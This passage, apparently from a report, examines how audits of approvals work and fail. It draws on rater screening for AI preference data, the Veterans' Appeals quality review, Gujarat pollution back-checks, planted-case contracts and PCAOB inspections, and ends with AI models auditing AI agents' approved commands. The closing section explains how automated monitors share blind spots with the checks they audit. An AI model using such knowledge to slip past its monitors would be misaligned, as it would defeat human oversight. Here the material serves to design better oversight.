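Meta's audit for its Community Alignment dataset is unusually well documented. Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons through an outside vendor from raters in five countries. Each rater first did ten training tasks. Across all raters, 9.4 percent of these tasks were attention tests, in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, the other answers might be a recipe, a joke and a text about booking a cruise. The company removed raters who failed two or more of these tests. It also held back each group of 500 raters until the group had passed at least 85 percent of them.

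Raters also had to explain in writing every choice they made during training and 28 percent of their choices afterwards. Meta's auditors and the vendor's managers graded the explanations from a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations as low, medium or high quality. A group could start the real work only if at least 85 percent of the explanations were medium or high quality. Later, the company removed raters who repeatedly wrote poor explanations, copied and pasted them, or seemed to have used AI to write them. In all, it removed more than 350 people for failing several checks.

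Grading raters' explanations is a sensible way to handle honest disagreement, because an auditor can accept a preference they don't share if the rater gives a relevant reason for it. But the grades also depend on how well raters write. Raters in Brazil, France, Italy and India had to write their explanations in English so that the vendor could audit them, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made it harder to recruit people with less education.

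Other projects audit the choices themselves. For *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a test of AI-generated video, inspectors re-examined a random 20 percent of each batch of ratings. If more than 10 percent of those were wrong, a different person redid the whole batch. This works best with large batches. In a batch of only 100, inspectors would see 20 ratings and reject the batch if they found three or more errors. A batch with 15 errors would still pass 38 percent of the time, and one with only eight would be rejected 20 percent of the time.

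*PhyGround* (2026), another test of AI-generated video, removed 107 of 459 raters, or 23.3 percent. It checked whether a rater gave nearly the same score to everything, gave identical scores on every question about a video, differed a lot from other raters, or behaved oddly on the platform. It removed only raters who looked abnormal in several ways. Disagreement with other raters was never enough by itself, because honest raters can be stricter or more lenient.

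Attention checks can also miss careless raters when every check has the same correct answer. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of harmful images, the correct answer to all five attention checks was "not at all harmful". A careless rater who marked everything as harmless would have passed all five and been perfectly consistent. The researchers therefore also flagged raters who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times and reviewed their work by hand. After all their checks, they marked 20 raters as low quality. A better set of attention checks would have included some plainly harmful images.

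Such detailed accounts are uncommon. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) surveyed research papers in which people judged long AI-written texts. Only 22 percent described any procedure to ensure the quality of the ratings, and only 6 percent described filtering out poor data. Some teams may have checked their ratings without reporting it, and commercial training projects may be stricter than academic evaluations.

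### What data firms do and what raters report

Many raters work for data firms that sell their judgments to AI laboratories, and public evidence about these firms is weaker. The blog post *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* describes layers of checking that such work may need, including automatic checks, golden questions, review by other raters, expert rulings on disputes, fraud detection, and a final check by the customer. The list is plausible, but it doesn't show how many items any particular firm rechecks or how often its reviewers object.

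凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a writer it calls Katya. She took work from Mercor, a data firm whose customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic, and had to agree to monitoring software on her computer. She wrote model answers and detailed criteria for judging answers, which other workers then reviewed. Managers didn't tell her which company's AI she was training or what the project was for. A rater in that position has little chance of learning from an audit, even if reviewers find mistakes.

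Other raters complain about the audits themselves. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and loss of access to work among the workers' problems. An anonymous contractor for the data firm Outlier writes on Glassdoor (*Deactivated without warning after being invited to a better project*, 2026) that they scored 5 out of 5 in a quality review and then lost their account for alleged violations. One of these was lip-syncing, although the job was to edit text. A single anonymous review can't show that the firm was wrong or that such cases are common. But raters who believe dismissals are arbitrary have less reason to think careful work will protect them.

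### Raters who use AI

In September 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* reported that several contractors who helped train OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI tools. Citing internal documents, it described audits for AI-assisted shortcuts at agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors. This press account doesn't report how accurate the audits were.

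Raters who ask a chatbot for the answer are a particular problem because they can pass most of the checks described above. The chatbot will probably answer golden questions correctly, since those questions were easy for a reward model. It may also give the same answer when an item is repeated, and it can write a fluent explanation. The company believes it is buying human preferences but receives a chatbot's. A strict pass mark can even encourage raters to use a chatbot.

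Firms therefore look for other signs, such as pasted text or unusual activity on the rater's computer. These signs will produce false accusations. If 10 percent of 1,000 raters use AI, and a detector flags 80 percent of them along with 5 percent of the others, it will flag 80 who used AI and 45 who did not, so more than a third of the people flagged will be innocent. Asking a flagged rater to explain a few choices in a live conversation would be fairer than dismissing them at once.

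### Whether audits make raters more careful

None of these studies compares raters who expected an audit with raters who did not. In the Prolific experiment, everyone faced checks and knew that a bonus depended on the checks. Meta used training, guidance, audits and removals together, so their effects cannot be separated.

An audit can improve the data by removing inaccurate raters, without changing anyone's behaviour. If 10 percent of raters guess and are right half the time, while the others are right 90 percent of the time, overall accuracy is 86 percent. Removing the guessers raises it to 90 percent. A company that wants to measure deterrence should therefore compare its raters' accuracy before it removes anyone.

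## How auditors come to pass nearly everything

If an auditor passes nearly everything, approvers are as free as if nobody were auditing them. The auditor may not be looking at the files. Even skilled auditors who read every file may pass nearly all of them if their employer counts very few things as errors. The Board of Veterans' Appeals is the best-documented case of careful auditors who rarely objected.

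### How the Board reviewed its judges

A veteran who loses an appeal at the Board, usually over disability benefits, can go to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, an independent court that can uphold the decision, reverse it, or send it back for the Board to decide again. In 1998, the Board set up a quality review programme in which staff attorneys re-examined a random 5 to 10 percent of judges' draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo before the decision went out. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions the court sent back.

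In 2023, GAO described how the Board's reviewers decided what counted as an error. They used checklists and looked only for errors that the Board called "undebatable", because officials thought reviewers had to respect the judges' discretion. Three kinds qualified: mistakes that could significantly affect a veteran's dealings with the Board, departures from proper procedure, and mistakes of fact or law that clearly changed the outcome. The reviewer raised each suspected error at a twice-weekly meeting, and it counted only if a majority of the reviewing attorneys and their chief agreed. The judge then received a memo recommending a correction, and could follow it, ignore it or dispute it. The Board's chief counsel settled disputes, but even a judge who lost one could leave the decision unchanged.

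Such a procedure filters out nearly every objection that lawyers might disagree about. Suppose five attorneys and their chief assess each suspected error independently. If 90 percent of lawyers would call an error undebatable, it has an 81 percent chance of being counted in the statistics. If 40 percent would, the chance is 8 percent. A single reviewer deciding alone would count that error 40 percent of the time.

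GAO itself had contributed to the narrow definition. In 2005, it noted that after its 2002 report, the Board had stopped counting errors that were unlikely to lead the court to reverse a decision or send it back. This kept trivial errors out of the accuracy rate, but it also made the rate depend on reviewers' predictions of what the court would do.

### What the natural experiment measured

Because the Board chose drafts for review at random, researchers could compare reviewed decisions with unreviewed ones. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) did so for nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 and found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent cases back. David Ames, a co-author, had been chief of the Board's quality review office. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article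 by Daniel Ho and David Marcus for the Stanford research institute SIEPR, adds that veterans appealed decisions that reviewers had declared free of error about as often as decisions nobody had reviewed.

Ho and colleagues call their estimates precise, and a rough calculation supports this. If reviewers examined 5 percent of cases and veterans appealed 8 percent of all decisions, the margin of error for the difference in appeal rates would be about 0.3 percentage points either way. But the programme could hardly have had a large effect, because reviewers objected to perhaps 7 percent of drafts. If veterans would have appealed those drafts at the usual rate, and the memos had prevented all of those appeals, the appeal rate among reviewed cases would have fallen only from 8 to 7.4 percent. Had the memos prevented half of them, the rate would have fallen by about 0.3 points, and the study could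 easily have missed the effect. The result is therefore strong evidence that the programme as a whole corrected little, but weaker evidence that individual memos were useless.

The comparison also cannot detect deterrence. If judges could not tell which drafts the Board would select, the prospect of review would have made them equally careful with every draft, so reviewed and unreviewed decisions would have improved equally. It would also miss learning, because a judge who read a memo in March could apply its lesson to every decision in April, reviewed or not.

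Some of the researchers' claims are stronger than this design can support. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the programme "failed on its own terms" because reviewed cases fared no better. But one of the programme's aims was to reduce returns from the court, and deterrence or learning could have done that across all cases, reviewed or not. Ho and Marcus make the broader claim that the programme was ineffective in improving decisions. To test that, the Board would have had to exempt some randomly chosen judges from review and compare their decisions with those of the other judges.

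There are other reasons to doubt that the programme deterred much. A judge faced a 5 to 10 percent chance of review by attorneys who objected to few drafts, and an objection led only to a memo that the judge could ignore. Judges were also short of time, and one told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." A typical case contained thousands of pages, and each judge had to decide 25 to 30 a week.

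### Why the court disagreed so often

For more than a decade, the Board reported that 91 to 95 percent of its decisions were accurate. Yet the court returned all or part of more than 80 percent of the cases that veterans appealed in fiscal years 2019 to 2022. Hennings reports in *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* that the share is still about 80 percent. He is a former Board judge who now works for a law firm that represents veterans.

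These figures are compatible because appealed decisions are not a fair sample. At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Examining the VA Appeals Process* (2024), the Board's vice chairman, Kenneth Arnold, said veterans appeal only about 8 percent of decisions. He called these a "very select class" in which the Board had been unable to say yes. If the court returns 80 percent of that 8 percent, it returns 6.4 percent of all decisions, which is close to the error rate the Board reports.

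But the decisions nobody appeals are not a fair sample either. Many of those veterans won something, or the Board sent their cases back to the benefits office for more work, so they had little reason to go to court. Others may have had a good case but had no lawyer or didn't want to wait longer.

Ho and Marcus avoid the problem by comparing the reviewers' and the court's verdicts on the same decisions. Reviewers found defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate. When veterans appealed decisions that reviewers had declared free of error, the court reversed or sent back about three quarters of them. Case selection cannot explain this disagreement, so the reviewers must have missed defects or applied a more lenient standard than the court.

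The Board replies that the court's standard is a poor measure of quality. About three quarters of the reasons for returning cases concern inadequate explanations, a term that Board officials told GAO is not defined in statute. Arnold testified that 78 percent of appeals come back through an agreement between the veteran's lawyer and the department's, without a judge of the court seeing them. When the court's judges rule on the merits, they uphold about 500 decisions a year and reverse only one or two dozen. In one case Arnold described, the veteran had received the full benefit he wanted, but his lawyers still had the case sent back twice for further explanation.

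This is a fair objection to treating every returned case as a wrong result, because a badly explained refusal can still be correct. But the department's lawyers must agree to these deals, and court officials told GAO that the deals generally acknowledge an error or a need for more information. A veteran also needs an adequate explanation to know whether a refusal is worth contesting. The share of decisions with serious defects is therefore unknown, and the Board's accuracy rate is not a good estimate of it.

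The reviewers and the court also tended to find different kinds of errors. From 2020 to 2022, the most common error reviewers found under the new appeals rules was sending a case back to the benefits office unnecessarily, which made up 31 percent of the total. Few veterans would take such a decision to court, since it isn't a final refusal. So reviewers could have been right about these errors without reducing the number of cases the court sent back.

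### GAO's findings and what has changed

GAO found that the Board's accuracy rate was also hard to verify. One official calculated it, and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original data for 2019 and 2020, and when it reconstructed them from memos and emails, the results did not match the rates it had reported. The Board also gave GAO two lists of errors under the new rules. For 2020, one had 208 errors and the other 199, and officials could not explain the difference.

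The Board knew little about what its reviews achieved. It did not record whether judges corrected the errors before issuing their decisions, and officials doubted that tracking this would be useful, since judges had the final say. It had not studied what caused the most common errors. Decisions on issues outside the Board's authority fell from about 20 percent of errors to 4 percent in 2022, but officials did not know why. Most judges and attorneys in GAO's discussion groups found the feedback generally helpful, but some preferred an unofficial blog about the court's rulings, which was often quicker and more detailed.

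GAO recommended written procedures for calculating the accuracy rate, a record of how judges respond to feedback, a plan to study the causes of errors, and a study of consistency between judges. The Board accepted the first three, two of them only in principle, and rejected the last. Since January 2024, according to GAO's *Board of Veterans Appeals*, more than one official has helped calculate the rate, and the Board's budget office reviews the calculation. Judges must now state in writing whether they accept each memo and are fixing the error. The Board also planned monthly reports to show judges which of their decisions the court had sent back. As of October 2024, GAO still listed all four recommendations as open. It was waiting for documents showing that the Board had put the first three into practice, and the Board still disagreed with the fourth.

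The Board told GAO that judges rejected only 0.35 percent of the feedback between October 2023 and April 2024. That seems too low to be a share of the feedback memos sent. If reviewers still checked about 300 cases a month and found errors in 8 percent of them, they sent about 170 memos in those seven months, and a single rejection would be 0.6 percent. If the Board instead divided by all reviewed cases, judges rejected about seven memos, or one in 23.

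Judges accepted nearly all the feedback, but this may reflect which errors reviewers raise more than whether the memos are now effective. Judges should rarely dispute errors that a committee has already judged undebatable. Ticking "accept" also doesn't necessarily mean that a judge has improved the decision.

### Why auditors stop objecting

SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* describes the Board's reviewers as an elite group of attorneys, and quotes Ames's suspicion, while he was in charge of them, that their work "was not benefiting veterans". They passed nearly everything mostly because of how the Board had organised the work, not because they were lazy or incompetent, and several of the same causes could affect an audit of any kind of approval.

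The most obvious cause is a deferential standard. An auditor who must find an undebatable error before objecting will pass decisions that most colleagues would have made differently. The earlier comparison of fresh judgments and clear errors showed good reasons for such a standard. The result is misleading, however, when the organisation reports the share of items without an undebatable error as its accuracy rate. A software company would make the same mistake if its auditors objected only to commands that had obviously destroyed something, and it then announced that 99 percent of its approvals were sound.

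The Board also had an interest in a high accuracy rate, which it used in annual reports and congressional hearings. SIEPR notes that such performance measures affect an agency's funding. Each error that reviewers found gave them a chance to improve a decision but lowered the published rate. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective "by design", because the accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors.

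A numerical target sharpens this conflict. For 2022, the Board set a goal of 92 percent and reported 91.9 percent for cases under the new rules. If reviewers had found errors in 142 drafts instead of 144, the Board would have met its goal. The narrow miss is slight evidence that nobody adjusted the verdicts to meet it. But when two borderline verdicts can decide whether an agency meets its public target, reviewers who report to that agency have a reason to give judges the benefit of the doubt.

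Objecting also takes more work than passing. At the Board, an objection required a place on the agenda, a majority vote, the chief's agreement and a memo, and it sometimes led to a dispute. A pass ended the matter, and GAO describes no later review of passes. An auditor in that position is as tempted to pass work as an approver whom nobody audits. Auditors can also face personal pressure, like the Facebook auditor whom moderators threatened in a car park.

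Workload adds to this temptation. For all of 2020 and half of 2022, staff shortages stopped the Board from recording why the court returned cases. Staff attorneys who draft decisions must complete 156 cases or 491 issues a year, according to their union, AFGE. A reviewer who knows that quota may forgive a thin explanation that a colleague wrote in a hurry.

It is hard to choose auditors who both understand the job and judge it independently. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022), an essay by Ho, Marcus and a former official of the Social Security Administration, argues that reviewers must be willing to judge independently, but adds that the people under review may respond better if they feel that reviewers understand their daily pressures. An auditor who has done the job will understand those pressures best, but may also be the most willing to excuse mistakes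 made under them.

The best evidence on how familiarity affects auditors comes from factories. Many companies use auditors to check whether their suppliers treat workers legally and safely. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had audited the factory before, and when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit. Less experienced or less trained teams also reported fewer violations, as did all-male teams.

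These auditors were not assigned at random, so other differences between factories may explain part of the pattern. Factories may also have fixed problems found on earlier visits. But the findings suggest that leniency has several sources. A supplier's money or a friendly relationship can make an auditor reluctant to report a violation, while poor training can keep the auditor from recognising one. Replacing an auditor who has grown too friendly with a supplier might therefore achieve little if the new auditor is badly trained.

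Finally, auditors have few errors to find, because the approver has already stopped some of the bad items. In the earlier table, only 1.2 percent of approvals were wrongful, so more than half of all 49-item samples would contain none. After several clean batches, even a conscientious auditor may expect to find nothing and stop searching sooner, as people do in visual search when targets are rare. Unlike the other causes, this one grows stronger as approvers improve.

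### Signs that an outsider can look for

A high pass rate alone doesn't show that auditors are too lenient. In the example above, an auditor who made no mistakes would pass 98.8 percent of approvals. The table lists more informative signs of leniency and why each could be misleading.

| Sign | Evidence from the Board or from factories | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Items that passed the audit do as badly in a later, independent check as items nobody audited | Veterans appealed passed decisions about as often as unreviewed ones | The later check applies a different standard |
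| The pass rate stays high when the work gets much harder or faster | The Board reported 94% accuracy for 2018, when its output rose by 62% | Extra staff, easier cases or better tools |
| An objection needs more people's agreement than a pass | An error counted only if a majority and the chief agreed | It protects approvers from unfounded criticism |
| The organisation that employs the auditors publishes their pass rate as its own achievement | The Board cited its accuracy rate to Congress | Nobody outside knows the work well enough |
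| Nobody can reproduce the rate from the original records | The Board lost the data for two years | Poor record-keeping |
| Nobody knows what happened after an objection | The Board did not track corrections before GAO's 2023 report | Approvers have a legal right to decide for themselves |
| Auditors who come back find less than new ones | Factory auditors reported fewer violations on return visits | The approvers have improved |

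The most useful comparison is with a later, independent check, because it tests the auditors' verdicts directly. Such a check can come from a court or, for approvals of AI agents' actions, from security incidents, restored backups and customers' complaints. An outsider could count how many of the approvals behind these problems an auditor had passed. There will usually be few such cases, and the outsider has to allow for the fact that mistakes are more likely to be noticed when they cause harm.

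Comparing auditors can also help identify lenient ones if the organisation assigns cases to them at random. Suppose auditors generally object to 1.2 percent of approvals, but one has passed 600 in a row. An auditor who objected at the usual rate would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing that. But this method cannot detect leniency that all the auditors share, and the Board's auditors voted on every error together.

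An outsider should also ask what counts as an error before looking at the rate. In 2010, the department's general counsel questioned how the Board's accuracy rates could be so high when the court returned so many cases. In 2017, about 100 staff attorneys told congressional committees that they had lost confidence in the Board, citing mismanagement, higher quotas and inadequate training. The Board kept reporting accuracy rates above 90 percent. The attorneys' complaints pointed to a problem that the published rate did not show, though staff complaints can be self-interested.

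## Checking the auditors

A back-check independently repeats some of an auditor's measurements or verdicts to find out whether the auditor is really looking. The court did this unintentionally for the Board of Veterans' Appeals, but only in cases that veterans chose to appeal. An organisation that runs its own back-checks can pick cases at random and warn auditors in advance. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers and the pollution regulator tested this in a randomised experiment and measured the effect on both the auditors and the factories they audited.

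### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's air and water. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the visits and laboratory tests for a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. Auditors known to be lenient could also expect more customers.

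The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers chose the auditor at random, and a central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which left the average unchanged.

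Late in the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table gives approximate results for all pollutants combined.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the legal limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Back-check readings within the legal limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap (false reports of compliance) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

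Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. For soot and dust, 73 percent of their readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. The new system reduced false reports by about 80 percent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so the new system did not just attract more honest auditors.

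Plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The worst polluters made nearly all of the reductions, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was just above the limit. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers have evidence that those readings were genuine.

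An audit of approvals has the same two steps. Back-checks may make auditors more honest, but approvers will respond only if an honest finding has consequences for them.

### Which part made the difference

The experiment cannot show which changes worked, because every plant in the new system got all of them. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would have had little effect alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings. With back-checks but no random assignment, plants could still have hired auditors known for leniency. Random assignment would not have helped if the fee was too low to cover the measurements.

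Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations in the second year, just when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, even though they already faced back-checks. But the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus, and other things changed that year. The number of audit firms working under the new system rose from 18 to 27. Auditors also saw how the pay formula would have scored their first-year readings, so feedback may have contributed.

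A company that copies the bonus should score auditors by comparing their verdicts with the back-checks case by case. The Gujarat formula instead averaged the differences between an auditor's readings and the back-checks, so a reading that was too high could cancel out one that was too low. An auditor of approvals who objected to the right number of cases but the wrong ones would get a perfect score under such a formula.

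Duflo and colleagues estimate very roughly that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They followed it for only two years and warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

Back-checks were also unusually informative in Gujarat because violations were so common. Under the old system, about 44 percent of readings were actually above the limit. If readings are independent, any five of them have a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation, so back-checks would soon expose an auditor who passed everything. But if only 1 percent of the approvals in an audit sample are wrongful, five back-checks have only a 5 percent chance of including one. Suppose an auditor examines 20 approvals a week and someone back-checks four of them. After a quarter, there is a 41 percent chance that the 52 back-checks have included at least one wrongful approval.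 Reaching 95 percent takes about 300 back-checks, or nearly a year and a half.

### Rahman's answer to the auditor who finds nothing

An auditor who looks carefully and finds nothing files the same report as one who never looks. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to check every night that the money in the till matches the bills. If Ann pays Bob a bonus for one particular report, whether a match or a mismatch, he will give that report every night without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count.

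In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights, Bob is paid only if he reports a mismatch. On the other nights, he is paid only if he reports none. Since Bob does not know what Ann has done, he has to count the money to know which report will earn his pay.

The same idea works for an auditor of approvals. Suppose the company plants ten made-up wrongful approvals among an auditor's 100 cases, and each case takes ten minutes to examine. The company pays 12 minutes' wages for each sound case the auditor passes and 120 minutes' wages for each planted case the auditor objects to. For simplicity, assume that the other 90 cases are all sound and that an auditor who examines a case always judges it correctly.

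| What the auditor does | Pay for sound cases | Pay for planted cases | Time spent | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examines every case | 1,080 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,280 minutes |
| Passes everything unread | 1,080 | 0 | 0 | 1,080 minutes |
| Objects to everything unread | 0 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 minutes |

Examining the cases is the auditor's best choice only if the auditor earns at least k/μ for each sound case passed and k/(1 − μ) for each planted case caught, where μ is the share of sound cases and k is the time a check takes. Here the minimums are 11.1 and 100 minutes. If only one case in 100 were planted, the second would rise to 1,000 minutes. Rahman acknowledges that the payments become arbitrarily large as planted cases become rarer, and that employers may be unable to make them.

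The payments must also be larger if the auditor is fallible. An auditor who notices only half of the planted cases would gain 680 minutes' worth of pay for the 1,000 minutes it takes to examine everything in the table, and so would do better to pass everything unread. Both minimum payments would have to double to make examining worthwhile again. The company could spend less by paying an ordinary wage for the 1,000 minutes and imposing penalties of the same size for wrong answers, but an auditor who looked and still missed half of the planted cases would then lose a lot of money.

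An auditor can also lose pay for honestly reporting a real wrongful approval. If a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann takes nothing, Bob loses his pay by reporting the mismatch. Rahman's contract avoids this in theory because the other employees do as they are told. A company would need someone else to examine each objection to a real case and reward the auditor if the objection is justified. These checks should take little time, because auditors who know their work will be checked have no reason to object at random.

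The scheme also depends on secrecy, and Rahman notes that it fails if the person told to misbehave warns the monitor. For approvals, the company can put an invented record straight into the auditor's queue without involving the approver, as long as nobody later counts it against a real person. The employees who invent the records could still leak them, so the company should keep that group small and separate from the auditors.

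Similar schemes already exist. Rahman's examples include investigators who smuggle nuclear material across the US border to test the guards, and police departments that drop wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether the officers hand them in. These examples show that such tests are practical, but not that they improve how people work the rest of the time.

### Inspecting the auditors of company accounts

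The largest long-running programme for checking auditors is in finance. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Its inspectors review selected audits and report a deficiency when the firm did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. A deficient audit is similar to a dishonest approval, because the auditor has signed off the accounts without checking them properly, even if the accounts are accurate.

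Daniel Aobdia studied these inspections while working at the PCAOB, with access to confidential data. According to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018), firms spent 9 percent more hours on a client's audit in the year after inspectors found a deficiency, compared with audits that were not inspected. Hours worked by partners, the most senior staff, rose by 20 percent. Two years later, these clients had to correct their published accounts less often. Firms also spent more hours on other audits run by the same office or partner.

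About 72 percent of inspected audits passed. Passing lowered the quality of the audit the following year and the hours spent on it the year after that. It made another inspection of the same audit less likely the next year, and the firm may also have inferred that it was doing more than the minimum. *The impact of the PCAOB individual engagement inspection process* (Aobdia, 2018) concludes that in several cases auditors move towards whatever level the inspectors require.

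Some of this may be chance. An audit with a deficiency may have had unusually few hours that year, and one that passed may have had unusually many, so the hours on both would tend to return to normal. But that would not easily explain the extra hours on uninspected audits. A company that audits approvals can at least keep the chance of selection the same after a clean result, so that passing doesn't give people a reason to relax.

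Other studies also find that inspections help. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, examined how often auditors warned that a client's internal financial controls were seriously weak. The predicted share of clients receiving such a warning was 2.0 percent at audit firms whose inspections had found few deficiencies and 5.2 percent at audit firms whose inspections had found many. The extra warnings tended to go to companies whose accounts were wrong, which suggests better auditing and not just more caution.

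Both studies compare firms after good and bad inspections, so neither shows how the prospect of inspection affects auditors. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) comes closer by comparing auditors in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with auditors in countries that barred them, all with clients listed in the United States. Auditors in countries that allowed inspections reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and gave more warnings that a client might not survive. The two groups did not observably differ before inspections began. Governments did not choose their policies at random, but the results are reasonable evidence of deterrence, learning or both.

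### What auditors object to, and how they prepare

Auditors have argued that many deficiencies are differences of judgment or missing paperwork. The increase in partners' hours suggests that paperwork isn't the whole explanation. In the profession's defense, the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* adds that a deficiency does not mean the accounts were wrong. Only one of the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. The deficiency rate therefore shouldn't be treated as a rate of false accounts, though auditors are still at fault for the missing evidence.

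A more practical problem is that firms can anticipate inspections. *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process* describes a model that uses only public data to predict which clients of the four largest firms the inspectors will choose, and its predictions are close to the actual selections. Aobdia and Petacchi find in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* that firms' own internal inspections are often predictable too. Teams concentrate their effort on the audits that will be inspected and return to their earlier level of effort after a good rating.

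Former senior staff at KPMG, one of the four largest firms, obtained the PCAOB's confidential list of planned inspections and had colleagues revise the files of those audits after the audit reports had come out. The SEC, the US financial markets regulator, reports in *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) that the firm had been under pressure to improve after a high rate of deficiencies. An SEC order states that the revisions substantially improved KPMG's 2016 inspection results. An audit of approvals should therefore use a log that approvers and auditors cannot edit, and draw the cases for back-checking only after the auditor has given a verdict.

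Random selection helps, but the PCAOB uses it for only part of its sample. The KU School of Business' *PCAOB risk-based inspection consequences evaluated using new model* reports that about 20 percent of inspections were randomly selected until 2019, and nearly 40 percent in 2021 and 2022. The rest target risky audits. When small offices put extra effort into clients likely to be inspected, the quality of their other audits was lower, apparently because staff time was limited.

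### Better audits or weaker inspections?

The PCAOB's recent results raise the same question about inspectors that the Board of Veterans' Appeals raised about auditors. Inspectors found deficiencies in 26 percent of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2022 and 2023, and in 20 percent in 2024. In 2025 the rate was 8 percent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 37 to 5 percent in two years. With 64 audits inspected at each firm, these declines are very unlikely to be due to chance.

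The article gives reasons to doubt that the firms improved so quickly. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14 to 17 percent. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget and staff. Firms can challenge findings in a draft report before publication, and the public never learns which findings were removed. The four final reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date, which may mean that some firms challenged their findings.

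Some of the improvement also appears to have come before the new board, whose chair took office in February 2026. In September 2025, the acting chair said preliminary results showed fewer deficiencies than in 2024 and credited the firms' efforts, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). But the acting chair did not say how large the fall was, and inspectors may have felt political pressure before the new chair arrived.

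Published deficiency rates cannot settle the question. An independent team could re-inspect a random sample of the 2025 audits by the 2024 standard, or Congress could compare the draft reports with the final ones. The article suggests that the firms' clients also ask for the drafts, which the law allows the firms to share. A company should likewise keep each auditor's first verdict, so that an outsider can see how many objections were dropped before the final figures.

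### AI models as auditors

An AI model could re-examine every approval in a log without tiring, which no human auditor has time to do. In Anthropic's study of planted commands, the automated check caught far more of them than the human testers did. But that study tested commands that had not yet run, while an auditor has to find the wrongful approvals that other checks missed.

This difference matters if the auditor makes the same mistakes as those checks. Suppose an AI check stops 89 percent of 1,000 dangerous commands, and a careless approver lets the other 110 through. An AI auditor with the same catch rate would catch 98 of them if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. If it repeated 60 percent of the first check's mistakes, it would catch only 44. An auditor built on the same model and given the same information might catch almost none. A company can learn little about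 this overlap from a supplier's advertised catch rate, so it should test an AI auditor on cases that its existing check has missed. With a hundred such cases, it could estimate the share of repeated mistakes to within about ten percentage points.

In the study of chip designs described earlier, AI models missed more of the bugs that language models had made than of the planted ones, which fits this concern. The bugs made by language models may have been harder to spot, but models may also find it hard to recognise mistakes that models tend to make.

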